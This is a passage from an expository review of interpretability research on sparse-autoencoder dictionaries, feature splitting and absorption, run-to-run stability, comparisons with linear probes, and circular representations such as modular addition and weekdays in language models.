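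The sparsity penalty relies on the assumption that features are rarely active and that their directions simply add. It also favours the description with the least total activation, which may not be the one the network uses. In the example of French and questions, a French question sits at the point (2, 0). Rebuilding it from a French latent along (1, 1) and a question latent along (1, −1) gives a penalty of 2√2λ, or about 2.83λ. A single "French question" latent along the first neuron's axis gives a penalty of only 2λ. An SAE with three latents, one each for French statements, English questions and French questions, can rebuild every point in the example perfectly. Its loss is lower than that of an SAE with only the French and question latents, even though the example has only two features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs trained on toy models have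 learned such false combinations, and lists as an open problem how far SAEs trained on language models do the same.

### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused on one with 4,096. They call the entries "features", but McDougall and colleagues prefer "latents" because what an SAE learns may differ from the features the network uses.

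One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, rising to 98% at high activations. The researchers searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic and found only one passage. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone studying neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic direction. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which shows that the model used it. But the latent did not respond to all Arabic text. For example, it was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active.

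The researchers picked this latent because it was easy to test. To compare latents and neurons more broadly, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored examples of both without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, since top examples alone can mislead. His score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted the examples, and whether it also fitted the tokens that the neuron or latent made more likely. The group considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median for latents, scored separately for each range of activation, was 12.

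That is a large gap, but it comes from one rater who helped write the paper, and from 412 activation ranges across 162 neurons and latents. The comparison also left out 460 latents that were never or almost never active. An automated test gave the same ranking by a smaller margin. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron or latent, and a language model then used the explanation to judge which tokens that neuron or latent made more likely. The judgements were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

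An SAE might find patterns in the text that the network never learned. To check this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The original SAE's richer latents therefore seem to depend on what the transformer learned.

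*Towards Monosemanticity* also measured how much of the MLP's effect on the model's loss the dictionary preserved. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, and a dictionary with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. These percentages include the contribution of latents that nobody can explain, so they overstate how much of the MLP researchers understood.

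Larger dictionaries also divide a feature into several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Surprisingly, the digit latent made another digit less likely to follow. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is a sign that the next token starts with something else.

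The researchers noticed these distinctions through the dictionary, but it didn't establish how many base64 features the network has. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They conjecture that larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features, though later comparisons found that even dictionaries of the same model can contain different features.

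### Up to 34 million latents

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries went unused. In the largest, 65% were active on none of the 10 million tokens the researchers checked, which left about 12 million in use.

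One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they set the latent to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

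This is good evidence that the direction affects the output in the way its label suggests, because the researchers chose the label using only the inputs that activated it. It is weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strength, since no normal input produces an activation close to ten times the maximum.

A latent for errors in computer code was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. The negative value is artificial, because the encoder's ReLU never outputs one. Still, the two interventions changed the output in opposite directions, which is harder to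 explain if the latent merely marks text about programming.

In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so most of them did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have a latent. The researchers estimated that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have one just for it. A concept without its own latent can still be represented by several broader latents together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

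Templeton and colleagues thought they might be short of a full inventory by orders of magnitude, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power:

- The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, which are only stand-ins for interpretability, and nobody knows the best balance between them.
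- The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate activations, because it charges more for larger ones.
- A network may spread a feature over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer can miss part of it.

The dictionaries also had latents related to deception and to biological weapons. The researchers warn against inferring much from this, because a model needs some encoding of lying to read a story about a liar. The existence of a deception latent doesn't show whether the model itself is lying.

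### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to a network that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. This allows an unusually direct comparison of the two representations, because the network's weights are the same in both cases. Gorton trained the SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many latents as neurons.

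*Zoom In* had described the curve detectors as together covering every orientation. Gorton measured how both neurons and latents responded to artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some latents closely matched the known detectors. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those detectors, where no single neuron responded strongly. Each of these latents is a combination of neurons, so the earlier researchers couldn't have found them by inspecting neurons one at a time.

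The SAEs also split the responses of some neurons that had puzzled earlier researchers. One neuron they couldn't categorise contributed to several latents, including some for changes in brightness in different directions and others for colour contrast. Another neuron responded to two curves with very different orientations. It split mainly into a latent for each curve, plus a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the latents researchers find depend partly on the sparsity penalty they choose.

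Gorton calls the paper a "very early report" and offers examples without a systematic survey. The experiments show what activates the new curve detectors, but they don't test whether later layers use them. Researchers could test this by removing the latent for one of the previously missing orientations. If a later circle detector relies on that latent, its response to circles should weaken. Gorton also trained the SAEs for two of the layers on only one branch, a subset of the layer's neurons, and later found that many features spread across branches, so more detectors may still be missing.

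### Dictionaries for open models

Training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use published ones. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each dictionary has between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar but approximate an MLP's output from its input.

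The new SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They also replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which depends on how many latents are active, not on how strongly. This removes the pressure to underestimate activations. There is still pressure to combine features, because a single "French question" latent adds less to the penalty than separate "French" and "question" latents.

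The group gave a few of the SAEs a short second round of training with an extra penalty for changing the language model's predictions. This penalty discourages an SAE from leaving out small parts of the activation that strongly affect the output, as an ordinary SAE can. Another technique, Matryoshka training, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations reasonably well on its own, which should help keep broad concepts from splitting into fragments. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits it with helping SAEs find more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues still list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

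They also report that researchers have no agreed measure of a good dictionary. In their test, a language model writes an explanation of a latent from examples and then tries to pick out other passages that activate the latent. Latents that activate less often tend to score better. The group was still looking for practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to basic research on tools like SAEs, even as it releases more of them.

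Other groups have continued to build dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and presents the SAEs as tools for developing models as well as interpreting them. Anyone can browse latents from both collections on Neuronpedia's public *Gemma-3-27B* and *Qwen3.5-27B* pages.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) trained dictionaries of 1,048,576 latents on three layers of a Qwen3 model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. It excluded activation vectors more than 20 times as long as the average because they made training unstable, so the dictionaries are untested on the model's most extreme activations. Reconstructions were less accurate in the middle layers than in early or late ones.

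Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries improve on neurons as much as the early comparisons suggested. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), for example, is subtitled *Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*.

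## Whether two dictionaries of the same model agree

If a dictionary lists units that the network really has, retraining it from a different starting point should produce roughly the same list. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical. It would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Tests of dictionaries for each of these properties suggest that a good part of what a dictionary contains comes from the method.

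### The same data, different random starts

An SAE starts training with random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

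Even identical dictionaries can list their latents in different orders, so the researchers first had to match each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This standard is much more demanding in hundreds of dimensions than in two, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

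The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for an MLP of the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents.

Many unmatched latents were still interpretable. They scored well on the same kind of explanation test that McDougall and colleagues used, although shared latents scored better on average. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The algorithm had paired it with a latent for characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Anyone who had trained only the second dictionary would have missed the latent for country names.

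Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents at each token and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies found agreement above 90%, but in smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate how consistent dictionaries are.

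Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a universal list of features. But two dictionaries can differ in their individual latents and still share a larger structure, just as the original and rotated axes in the example of French and questions describe the same plane.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test compares only decoder directions, which makes it easier to pass. More training didn't remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

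Removing a random set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of the unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. But as a group, the unstable latents' directions filled a region with fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and this region was much the same from one run to the next, so the unstable latents were not random.

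Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can choose directions in such a crowded plane in many equally good ways. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way, but the experiment suggests that dictionaries may disagree where the network has real structure that single directions describe badly.

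### What a larger dictionary adds

Completeness and atomicity are easier to test by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They call a latent novel if adding it lowers the reconstruction error, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They use reconstruction latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

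Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's latents by whether the smaller dictionary contained a similar decoder direction. By this rule, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and successively larger dictionaries kept adding new latents.

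Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single older latent, as expected from feature splitting. Others resembled several older latents, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them into one, as with the "French question" latent in the earlier example.

To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as if it were an activation. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and described each of 49,152 latents with about four of them. The entries for an Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Those for a rugby latent included sports, words beginning with R, and Ireland. A language model given only the explanations of the entries picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared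 with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain regular combinations, but weaker evidence about how the network works. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it left out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Although several directions roughly add up to Einstein's, the network may not build its representation of him from them. It may represent him as a single concept whose direction is close to those of other scientists and other Germans. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

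### Feature absorption

Splitting does little harm as long as researchers notice it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L", and a researcher who wants both can use both. The problem they named feature absorption is harder to spot. A latent appears to track a general feature but is inactive on certain examples, where a more specific latent represents that feature instead.

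Their main case comes from a published dictionary for an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 responds to tokens that begin with S, but it is inactive on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, is active instead. Someone looking at latent 6510's examples could easily miss this exception and label it as responding to every token that begins with S.

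The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one latent at a time. Removing latent 1085, the latent for the word "short", harmed the model's answer far more than removing any other. They had also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space indicates an initial S. When they took this direction out of latent 1085 before removing the latent, the removal no longer had a significant effect. So latent 1085 was also supplying the information that the word starts with S. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe's, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of this information.

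A small example shows why training produces this. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for whatever else is particular to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation is **s** for other S words and **s** + **w** for "short". Two latents can rebuild both activations perfectly in either of these ways:

| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Active on other S words | Active on "short" | Total activation on "short" |
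|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | **s** and **w** | First | First and second | 2 |
| Absorbed | **s** and **s** + **w** | First | Second only | 1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the first latent's encoder reads the direction **s** − **w**. This gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short", which is exactly the gap that Chanin and colleagues observed. They also consider everything in between, with a number δ that runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The first latent reads **s** − δ**w**, and the second writes **w** + δ**s**. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average total activation is

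p(2 − δ) + q

where p is the probability of "short" and q that of any other S word. The total falls as δ rises, so an L1 penalty pushes the SAE all the way to absorption. The loss given earlier for Templeton and colleagues' SAE also charges for the length of each decoder direction. In that case the cost for "short" falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, so absorption still pays, though less.

One feature occurring only alongside another is enough to cause absorption. In artificial data with four independent features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature appeared only together with another, the SAE showed absorption. They then tested hundreds of published dictionaries, plus some of their own, and found absorption in every one, with higher rates in wider or sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because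 it includes only cases where a single latent clearly takes over. Their tests on language models covered only first-letter features, so the rates may be quite different for other features.

Comparing dictionaries trained from different random starts is unlikely to reveal absorption, because the penalty rewards it in every run. Two dictionaries could have matching latents that are both inactive at "short". SAEs with an L1 penalty, which agree best across random starts, also showed absorption. Agreement between runs may therefore only mean that the method makes the same mistake each time, though disagreement is still a reason to doubt that a latent is a unit of the network.

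### Dictionaries of random networks

A dictionary should look worse if it is trained on a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues found that it did for their one-layer transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized the rest. They also tested the models before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

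They trained an SAE on each version and had a language model explain 100 latents per SAE. The language model then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

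An SAE can score well on a random network because the network still passes on information about which token it received. The SAE can learn a latent for a single word, and "responds to this word" is a correct explanation that is easy to apply. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers track more abstract features. In random models the spread tended to be lower and didn't grow with depth. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference between the dictionaries.

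Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned, and they recommend random networks as a routine comparison. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their argument seems right, since the score only measures whether a description fits a latent. Stability across random starts is a better check here. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomized the weights of GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though the explanations could still score well.

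### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary that isn't canonical might still be the best tool for a particular job. For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative is a linear probe. Chanin and colleagues compared the two at detecting a word's first letter, using the dictionary latent closest to each letter's probe. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the probes. The sparser ones tended to miss words that start with the letter, and the less sparse ones tended to flag words that don't. The probes were trained on labelled examples and the dictionaries were not, but someone who already knows which concept to look for can usually collect such examples.

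In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes trained directly on the activations outperformed probes that could use only SAE latents, particularly on requests unlike those in the training data. The gap on these unfamiliar requests is the more serious result, because many had hoped that latents would capture the concept itself and so carry over to new situations.

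*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks steering as well as detection. Steering a model means making it write about a given concept, for instance by raising the activation of a latent, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAEs were not competitive. For detection, a better method was to take the average activation on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and use the difference as the direction. This method takes a few lines of code and doesn't require a dictionary.

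### The replies

Matryoshka, or nested, dictionaries, whose inner part must reconstruct the input on its own, are mainly meant to reduce absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the inner part and the "short" latent is not. If absorption is complete, the inner part reconstructs nothing on "short". Absorption of degree δ adds δ² to the inner part's squared error and saves λδ in the L1 penalty, where λ is the penalty's strength. If the inner error counts as much as the full error, the best δ is λ/2 instead of 1, so absorption nearly disappears when the penalty is small. This works only if the general latent is in the inner part and the specific one is outside it, which training doesn't guarantee.

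Nesting may also make dictionaries less sensitive to random initialization. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, which requires good reconstructions at several levels of sparsity at once. Of its latents, 2.8% were unstable, compared with 9.8% for an ordinary TopK SAE, but it explained less of the variance (87.6% versus 89.2%).

Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, address instability more directly. They tie each latent's direction to averages of real activations, so the random start has less influence on the result. This doesn't obviously prevent absorption, because the absorbing latent in the example above points along **s** + **w**, which is itself a real activation. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the latents of several runs, keep those that reappear most often and train briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was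 more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as before, but the extra runs take more compute.

None of these changes would make a latent a better detector than a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) respond in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the concept is known in advance, and that SAEs are more useful when it isn't. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a latent that separates encoded text from other base64 strings without setting out to look for one, and no probe would have led them to it.

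The other objections also matter less for discovery than for monitoring. A monitor for harmful requests is unreliable if it misses arbitrary cases, but a latent for words starting with "s" can still lead a researcher to the idea that the model tracks first letters, even if it fails to activate on "short". Disagreement between runs can even help with discovery, since a second dictionary may contain interpretable latents that the first lacks. But because of that disagreement, researchers can't conclude that a model has no encoding of a concept, such as deception, just because one dictionary has no latent for it.

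A discovery still needs a separate test because, as the random networks show, even a latent with a convincing explanation may reflect nothing the network learned. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat their choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. To test a latent, they could collect new examples of the concept it suggests, including some on which the latent is inactive, and train a probe on them. If removing the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour even on the examples where the latent is inactive, the concept is probably real and the dictionary misses some instances of it.

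## Circles, frequencies and curves in activation space

In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, dictionaries became unstable where many features shared one plane. Real networks seem to store some quantities in a similarly crowded way. A network may arrange the many possible values of a quantity, such as the day of the week or the length of a line of text, along a circle or some other curve instead of giving each value its own direction. Researchers use the term manifold for a curve or surface along which a quantity varies smoothly. A value is then most naturally described by its position on the curve, which a list of neurons or separate directions does not show.

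### Addition on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which you add the numbers and subtract 12 whenever the total passes 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got those pairs right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

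To find out how the network did it, they took a Fourier transform of the weights that turn each number into a vector. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes over the list. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in these weights, and the rest of the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

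Each frequency gives every number two coordinates, a sine and a cosine, which place the number on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The network works with the sines and cosines, not with the angles themselves. It can combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

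cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 7 and 8 on the clock, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

In the trained network, the attention heads and the MLP do this multiplication. The output weights then give each possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. With 113 numbers and a single frequency, the next-best answer would always score above 0.998. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer. If the clock also used frequency 5, which puts each hour 150 degrees after the last, 3 o'clock would score 2 in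 total, its neighbours would score 0, and no other hour would score more than 1.

This pattern would be hard to spot from top examples. A cosine wave of frequency 42 is highest at 0, followed by 35, 78, 70 and 43, which look unrelated. The neurons were easy to describe only once the frequencies were known. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency then accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

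### Tests of the algorithm

The sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activation space. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. When they kept only these directions, the loss halved. This improvement is tiny because the loss was already near zero, but it suggests that the rest of the activation was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

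The researchers also took networks from partway through training and kept only the key frequencies in their output scores. The loss of these stripped-down networks began to fall thousands of passes before the full network succeeded on new pairs. The algorithm had been forming gradually, which the accuracy curve didn't show, and the sudden jump in accuracy came when training removed what the network had memorized. The notation made this measurement possible, because the researchers had to know which frequencies to keep.

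*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network trained on modular addition. But similar networks can also solve the task differently. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), Zhong and colleagues described a separate "pizza" algorithm that also works from circular encodings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions work on models without attention, in which researchers found algorithms that don't use the trigonometric identities. So researchers who find a circle still have to work out what the network does with it.

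### Choosing the coordinates

The transformer received each number as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 36 comes after 35. The researchers supplied that order because they knew the task was addition. The choice had some basis, since the paper credits Tom Lieberum with noticing periodic patterns early in the work. But a Fourier transform reveals such patterns only if the inputs are in a suitable order.

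Multiplication modulo 113 needs a different Fourier transform from addition. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that under multiplication the numbers from 1 to 112 form a cycle of length 112, which has its own Fourier decomposition. One way to go round the cycle is to start at 1 and keep multiplying by 3, which gives 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on. If a network used waves along this cycle, a researcher who listed the numbers in their usual order would find each wave spread across all the frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) accordingly calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition.

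### Circles of weekdays and months

Calendars also involve modular addition, so Engels and colleagues looked for circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They wanted to distinguish features that need several dimensions from groups of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other and are usually both nonzero.

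To find such features, they grouped the latents of an SAE by the similarity of their directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Among 1,000 groups they scored for irreducibility, the weekdays ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. They found few other groups they could interpret and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

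They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At the weekday's token, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation did. When they tested points across the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

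In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. To work out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. The researchers located a small subspace that holds the sum and copied its contents from month questions into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected total, such as 14, or, oddly, that total plus 100. It never gave a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, made the model answer February.

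The model also represents the total on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in decimal arithmetic. Guessing the coordinates from the task worked well for addition modulo 113, but here it would have led a researcher to look for a period of 12 and miss the addition. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

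These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the input to the calculation, and their results are good evidence that models read the day or month from the circle, but weaker evidence about how the models then do the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so other models may still use rotation.

### Seven points or a ring

Drawing a circle through the seven weekdays implies that the points between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, so the circle may represent time continuously.

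In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an early layer's activation along it at a steady pace. The model's output hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes in a similar experiment, but they had intervened close to the output, leaving few later layers to turn a gradual change into a jump.

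Clock times shifted the activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction away from the ring changed it by one to two hours. So the model encodes the time of day, but it doesn't seem to use the ring to do so.

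Expressions of uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre, without moving it from one day to the other. In ordinary web text, the context tended to shift all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the activations fell into seven clusters. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are a naturally discrete concept, and that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive to small changes. Still, several independent tests support their conclusion, and the arcs between the days seem to be the researchers' addition rather than part of the model's representation.

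### Counting characters in a line

The length of a line is a better candidate for a continuous quantity. Emails, source code and many other texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but the tokens it receives don't come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026; first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

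Researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged a language model's activations at each count of characters so far in the line. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The count therefore doesn't increase along a single direction, even though a linear formula predicts it from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985.

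The researchers explain the curve as a compromise. If the counts lay along a straight line, they would either be too close together to tell apart or need enormous activations at the far end. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends repeatedly through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable without enormous activations.

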